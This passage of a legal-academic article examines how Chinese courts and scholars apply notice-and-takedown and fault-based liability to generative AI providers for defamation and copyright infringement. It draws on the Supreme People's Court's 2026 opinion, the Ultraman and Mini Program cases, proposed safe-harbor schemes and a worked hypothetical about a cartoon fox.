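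A group of scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a much more direct link between regulation and civil liability. Article 66 of their unofficial draft, translated by DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), would tie civil liability to breach of the draft law's own duties. The legislature would then have chosen the link openly, which partly addresses Yao's complaint that judges create it case by case. But Yao's question about whom each duty protects would remain, because many duties in an AI law have nothing to do with the person suing.

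### The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, a 24-article opinion on handling AI disputes. China had no comprehensive AI law at the time. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, describes the opinion as a judicial policy document. It carries considerable authority with the lower courts, but it is not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation and does not create new law.

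Article 3 makes ordinary fault the basis of liability unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it poses, what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. The article does not list compliance with administrative rules as a factor, but it does not forbid judges to consider it, so Yao's proposed filter would still be useful.

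For companies, the most important provision is Article 7, on personality rights such as reputation and privacy. If a model automatically generates content that violates these rights, and the provider does not promptly take necessary measures after a notice, the provider is liable for the harm. If a user maliciously prompted the model to produce the content, the user is liable, and a provider that ignores a notice may be liable as well. The notice must meet the Civil Code's requirements for such notices.

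The court's reasons closely resemble the usual case for safe harbors. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) that providers cannot foresee every prompt and produce too much output to predict, review and intercept each infringement. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), in the *People's Court Daily*, reports that the drafters also considered infringement by generative AI very similar to traditional online infringement. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), in the same newspaper, describes the Civil Code's notice rule as applying "by reference" (参照适用), which is closer to Xiong's analogy than to Xu's direct application.

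The analogy is strained when a model defames someone without being prompted to. Unlike a forum post, a false statement that a model invents has no human author who is the main wrongdoer. Article 7 therefore makes the provider solely liable in that situation, even though it borrows the notice procedure from a rule about helping or tolerating someone else's wrong. Article 7 also leaves the victim's position before the notice unclear. Article 3 would still allow a claim that the provider had been careless earlier, but the emphasis on notice may discourage judges from accepting one.

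The lower courts had already disagreed about false output. In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a user who had received wrong information about a university campus from a chatbot, along with a promise of 100,000 yuan if the answer proved wrong. Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that neither side appealed and that the courts now apply a fault-based standard. In another case, mentioned in the *People's Court Daily* account, a court held a provider liable after its model generated false criminal accusations. The two results are compatible if courts weigh the harm, since a user can check a campus address and is merely inconvenienced if it is wrong, while a false accusation injures a person who may never have used the service.

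Copyright follows a different rule. A company cannot avoid liability by pointing out that AI generated the work. Li Jian, the head of the court's intellectual property division, says the company's liability should match its control and duty of care. These depend on the technology and business model, the company's part in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the company took and how much it earned (Liu Yan, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, *China Youth Daily*).

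These factors let a court treat the two kinds of Ultraman service differently without first deciding whether each provider is a "producer" or an "intermediary". A company that trains and runs its own image generator supplies the data and controls the model, so it will normally owe more care than a platform that stores a model trained by a user. A company that licenses a finished model falls in between, because it may have no influence over the training but can still block prompts and check outputs.

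The opinion also changes what each side must prove. A copyright owner must present initial evidence that the defendant's AI generated the work and that the work is substantially similar to the original. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, training process and the model's operation. Hosts seldom face such questions, because how a video site built its software has little to do with who uploaded a film. The court did not decide whether training on works without permission is itself infringement, after what Li described as wide disagreement during drafting.

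## What notice and takedown can mean when a model produces the content

The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion lets people defamed by a chatbot use the Civil Code's notice procedure, which suits posts and uploads. An uploaded film has a web address, an uploader who can answer the complaint, and a file that the host can delete. A picture that a model generates in a private session may have no address and nobody to defend it, and deleting it does not stop the model from generating it again.

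### A platform that could not delete one item

Chinese courts faced part of this problem before generative AI, in a case about WeChat Mini Programs. These are small apps built by other companies that users open inside Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, without installing anything. Daodou held an exclusive license to a series of online psychology tutorials and found copies in three Mini Programs run by another company, Baizan. It sued Baizan and Tencent, and wanted Tencent to take the programs down.

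Wang (2022), in *Application of the "Notice and Takedown Rule"*, explains why Tencent could not delete the tutorials. The files were on Baizan's server, and WeChat only connected users to it. Tencent could have cut the connection, but that would have shut down each program entirely. In February 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the law requires targeted removal. It compared Tencent to a company that merely transmits data and concluded that notice and takedown did not apply to Tencent.

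The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the result for different reasons. It found that Mini Programs did not fit any of the four services in the 2006 regulation, so Article 36 of the Tort Liability Law governed. Tencent was not at fault under that article because Daodou had not notified it and it did not know of the copying. The judges agreed that closing a whole program would be disproportionate to the harm. But they added that, after a valid notice, a provider that cannot delete the infringing item must still take any other feasible and reasonable measures.

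The appeal court's approach is more useful for AI. A provider cannot find and delete a file for a cartoon character inside its model, and withdrawing the whole model would be like closing the Mini Program. Under the first court's reasoning, such a provider might have no duty to the rights holder after a notice, whereas under the appeal court's reasoning it has to look for another effective measure.

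The first judgment also contains the contradiction Yao describes. The judges exempted Tencent from takedown but said that the Cybersecurity Law required it to actively review for pornography, terrorism, gambling and other obviously illegal material. They did not explain how Tencent could review material on servers when it could not access them to remove a tutorial.

### Xu Wei's case for applying the rule directly

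Xu Wei reads the Chinese notice rule as a basis for liability. On this reading, the victim relies on the rule by showing that the provider received a valid notice and failed to act, so an AI company does not first have to show that it belongs to a protected kind of service.

This works well for a victim whose notice the provider ignored, but less well for harm that came before the notice. In a 2025 article on damages, Xu argues that a provider is usually not at fault before it receives a notice. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, disagrees in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), a study of AI and the right to reputation. Cheng treats the output as the provider's own act because the provider shapes it through the training data, the algorithm and the model. On this view, a provider is liable whenever it was at fault and cannot use the lack of a notice as a defense. The two views are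 compatible for harm after a notice, but a victim would do better under Cheng's for the first false statement.

Yao wrote about generative AI in a 2025 article on AI search services. Cheng cites it for the view that these services are not technical service providers, because they rework what they find instead of merely linking to it. The article's title refers to a system for exempting such services from liability, which suggests that Yao does not think the classification rules out every exemption.

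### Identifying the content and hearing the other side

A notice normally has to say where the infringing content is. Xu would accept a record of the conversation and screenshots in place of a web address, and would let someone other than the rights holder send them. Letting others send them is sensible because, if a chatbot calls a local doctor a fraud, a patient is more likely than the doctor to see it.

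A screenshot is easier to fake than a web page that the provider can open and inspect. The provider can enter the same prompt, but may get a different answer, and it may also have its own records. Xu notes that OpenAI keeps users' records for 30 days and suggests using them to count how often a model has produced an infringing item. The same records could confirm a complaint if it arrives before they are deleted.

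Even a genuine screenshot may not show that anyone has suffered harm. If the doctor asked the chatbot about himself, nobody else has seen the answer. Cheng would say that the provider has not published anything, because a reputation suffers only when a third person learns of the statement. But Xu, discussing private information, reasons that anyone could ask the same question, so the information counts as public even if nobody has asked it. For false statements, Xu would treat the output as initial evidence of harm and let the provider rebut it. Cheng's position is sound for damages, but Xu's makes more sense for a notice, because the doctor wants to prevent the next answer and should not have to find someone else who has already read one.

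The counter-notice is harder to replace. On a video site, the uploader can reply that it holds a license. The user of an image generator may have closed the window and forgotten the picture, and when a model invents an accusation unprompted, there is no user to reply. Xu does not think this gap is enough reason to reject the notice rule. The victim needs a remedy just as much when nobody can answer the notice. But a measure against future output also affects people who never learn of the notice, such as a user who wants to draw a lawful parody of the character.

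Xiong Qi gives these users more weight. Because providers tend to act on every notice immediately, Xiong would require them to forward notices and maintain a working channel for counter-notices as part of their necessary measures. Chinese courts have already treated forwarding as a necessary measure in some cases, because it warns the infringer, but they have paid less attention to the user's reply. An AI provider would have to open this channel to users whose later prompts it refuses. Otherwise the channel would protect only the person who made the original picture, who may no longer care about it.

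### What there is to remove

Notice and takedown works almost unchanged when a user publishes something the platform can delete. In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, users shared LoRA models, which are small add-ons that adjust a larger image model to draw a particular character or style. Ma and colleagues report that the court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, stop offering the add-ons, and take measures to prevent further infringement. The court also awarded 30,000 yuan.

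In November 2025, the Jinshan District Court in Shanghai decided a similar dispute over Medusa, a character from the animated series *Fights Break Sphere*. It held that the user who trained and published the Medusa add-on had directly infringed, while the platform had not directly infringed and had taken reasonable care. In both disputes, a notice could identify a published add-on, and the user who published it could reply.

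The Guangzhou service had only its general image generator, and the court there ordered the company to adopt technical measures to stop users from generating infringing pictures. In Xu's account, the main change that AI brings to "necessary measures" is that the provider has to prevent future infringements, whereas a host deals with one that has already happened. The provider would warn its users in general instead of one uploader, and would restrict or ban users who induce the model to produce harmful content. Measures based on security, such as a deposit from the accused party, would no longer apply.

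Pictures and statements that users have already received are a separate problem. For false statements, Xu suggests that the provider send a correction to the users who saw them, if it can identify those users at reasonable cost and without breaching their privacy. Otherwise, it could publish corrections on a dedicated page. A direct message is better, because few people who have read a false answer about a doctor will look for a corrections page.

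### How far a provider can prevent a repeat

The simplest measure is to block words in prompts. Xiong doubts that this achieves much, because users can find other words. It also blocks too much, because similar prompts produce different pictures, and blocking a character's name stops all of them, including some that may be fair use.

A filter on the output does not depend on the user's wording. Xiong argues that video platforms' frame-by-frame matching fails for AI because the model produces something new, and a character in a new pose matches no stored frame. That is a good objection to exact matching, but Xiong does not discuss software that recognizes a character in any pose.

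Xu is more optimistic. Citing Cui Guobin, Xu argues that copyright filters are maturing and that repeat infringements of copyright are often easier to prevent than those of other rights. The difference is plausible, since software can compare a picture with a character but cannot determine from a sentence whether the doctor committed fraud. Neither article includes tests of how often such filters fail, so a court would need expert evidence about the particular service.

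The provider could also change the model's parameters, the numerical values that are set during training and determine what it produces. Xiong argues that nobody can yet say why a trained model occasionally reproduces a protected work or which training material is responsible. Deleting the work from the training data would not change the model until the provider retrained it.

Xiong makes one exception. If evidence shows that a particular prompt consistently produces particular infringing content, changing the relevant parameters becomes a necessary measure. Xiong draws an analogy with search engines, which do not have to check every result in advance, so the duty arises only once the link between prompt and output is apparent.

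The argument is not entirely consistent. Xiong bases this duty on what the provider should have known, but then excludes parameter changes from the measures that follow a notice, again because the cause of a repeat is unknown. The two passages are compatible if a notice alone is not enough to require parameter changes but proof of a steady link between the prompt and the output is. A studio could supply that proof by running the same prompt fifty times and attaching the results, which would not be difficult for a famous character. This would not help against a company that licenses its model from a developer and cannot change the parameters.

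Xiong would also require a provider that receives a valid notice to label the disputed content as possibly infringing. A label would restrict users less than a block and might discourage them from posting the picture. But to label a new picture of the character, the provider must first recognize the character in it. If its software can do that, the provider could also withhold the picture, so the reason to prefer labels is that they protect lawful uses.

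Xu does impose a limited duty to prevent repeats after a notice. Its extent depends on the business model and the state of the technology, and it expires after a period. If the content can no longer be generated, the provider must tell the person who complained. The time limit spares the provider from keeping an ever-growing list of permanent blocks, but it burdens rights holders, since copyright lasts for decades and a studio might have to keep renewing its notices.

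If the content reappears, the provider is therefore not automatically in breach. Xu says a provider that promptly took the necessary measures is not at fault, while one that did nothing may have acted intentionally. If the provider blocked only some of the prompts that produce the content, its fault depends on the kind of measure and how well it worked.

Xu also considers whether a victim can recover damages for repeats that have not yet happened. A court could award such damages if another repeat is likely and the available measures would do little to prevent it. The court would judge the likelihood as of the trial, with help from technical experts. Xu concedes that current Chinese law seems to require near certainty, in which case the risk of a repeat could only affect the size of an award for past harm.

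Xu does not expect damages to change providers' behavior, because a model may harm many people slightly, few of them will sue, and each can prove only a small loss. Xu therefore concludes that administrative penalties are also needed. Yao's 2018 argument does not rule this out, because Yao objected to courts treating a breach of administrative duties as civil fault, not to regulators enforcing those duties.

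### Proposals for new safe harbors

Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan propose giving providers legal protections in exchange for specific duties, instead of extending the existing rule. A developer that met their conditions could train on works without prior permission and would not have to make its model unlearn them. At the output stage, the provider would have to remove duplicate works, handle complaints, reduce overfitting (a model's tendency to memorize its examples), counter malicious prompts, and filter for works when rights holders ask. In return, it would no longer face the uncertainty of an abstract standard of infringement. A studio could have its works filtered and would receive a share of the collective compensation, but it could no longer demand a new model.

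Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, sort the safe harbor by type of output.

| Type of output | Relation to the user's input | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Twin (孪生) | Very slight changes to it | Warn of possible infringement and block promptly |
| Accompanying (伴生) | A different expression of it | Respond to notices in graduated steps, with stronger measures for repeat infringement |
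| Native (原生) | A creative expression of it | Act on specific knowledge of an infringement |

They would interpret the safe harbor's conditions broadly for twin content, apparently so that a provider that meets the added duties can keep its protection. The provider gains most for native content, where it would rarely be liable for an infringement that merely looks obvious.

The scheme suits a user who uploads a picture and asks for small changes, but it is harder to apply to a text prompt. A picture of Ultraman contains far more than the word "Ultraman", so it looks native when compared with the prompt, yet it may be nearly a copy of the original character. The risk to the copyright owner comes from its resemblance to the character, which the categories do not measure.

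In *From Safe Harbours to AI Harbours*, Lin and Guan (2025) start from section 512 and divide the duties by role. Data suppliers, model developers and the companies that deploy the models would each gain immunity by performing their own duties, which for a data supplier include disclosing where the data came from. This would help with licensed models, because a deployer would not have to repair parameters that only the developer can change. Yang Xianbin also wants exemptions that vary by type.

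### One notice worked through

Suppose a studio owns Captain Rust, a cartoon fox with a dented orange helmet and a torn green cape. An image generator produces the character when a user types its name. The studio sends the provider the prompt, a screenshot and its copyright registration, and the provider blocks the name the same day. A week later, another user asks for "a heroic fox in a dented orange helmet and torn green cape" and gets Captain Rust. None of these writers discusses this example, so the answers below are inferences from their positions.

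Under Xu's approach, the second picture does not by itself make the provider liable. A court would ask how much the block achieved and whether a better measure was available at reasonable cost. If nearly all such pictures came from prompts that used the name, the block may have been enough for the time being. The studio should then send the provider the new prompt, and the provider would have to extend its measures, perhaps by filtering the pictures themselves. The provider could also restrict a user who keeps rewording prompts to get around the block. The studio would normally bear the cost of its first notice, but could recover the cost of later ones if the provider had failed to act on the first in time.

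For Xiong, the provider's duty would depend on whether the new wording consistently produces Captain Rust or did so only once. If it does so consistently, the provider must change the relevant parameters. If it did so only once, the provider must label the disputed content and give users a way to object, but need not search for every other description of the fox. The answer would be different if the provider had suggested the wording to users, because it should then have foreseen the result.

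Huang and Yang's proposal would require a filter for the character once the studio asked for one, so a block on the name alone would probably not be enough. If the provider installed a proper filter and met the other conditions, it should keep its protection when one picture gets through.

Under Wang and Gu's approach, the provider would have to block promptly if the picture counts as twin content. If it counts as accompanying content, the provider would have to respond more strongly to the second complaint than to the first. If it counts as native content, the studio would have to show that the provider knew of this particular infringement, and a notice about the name might not prove that.
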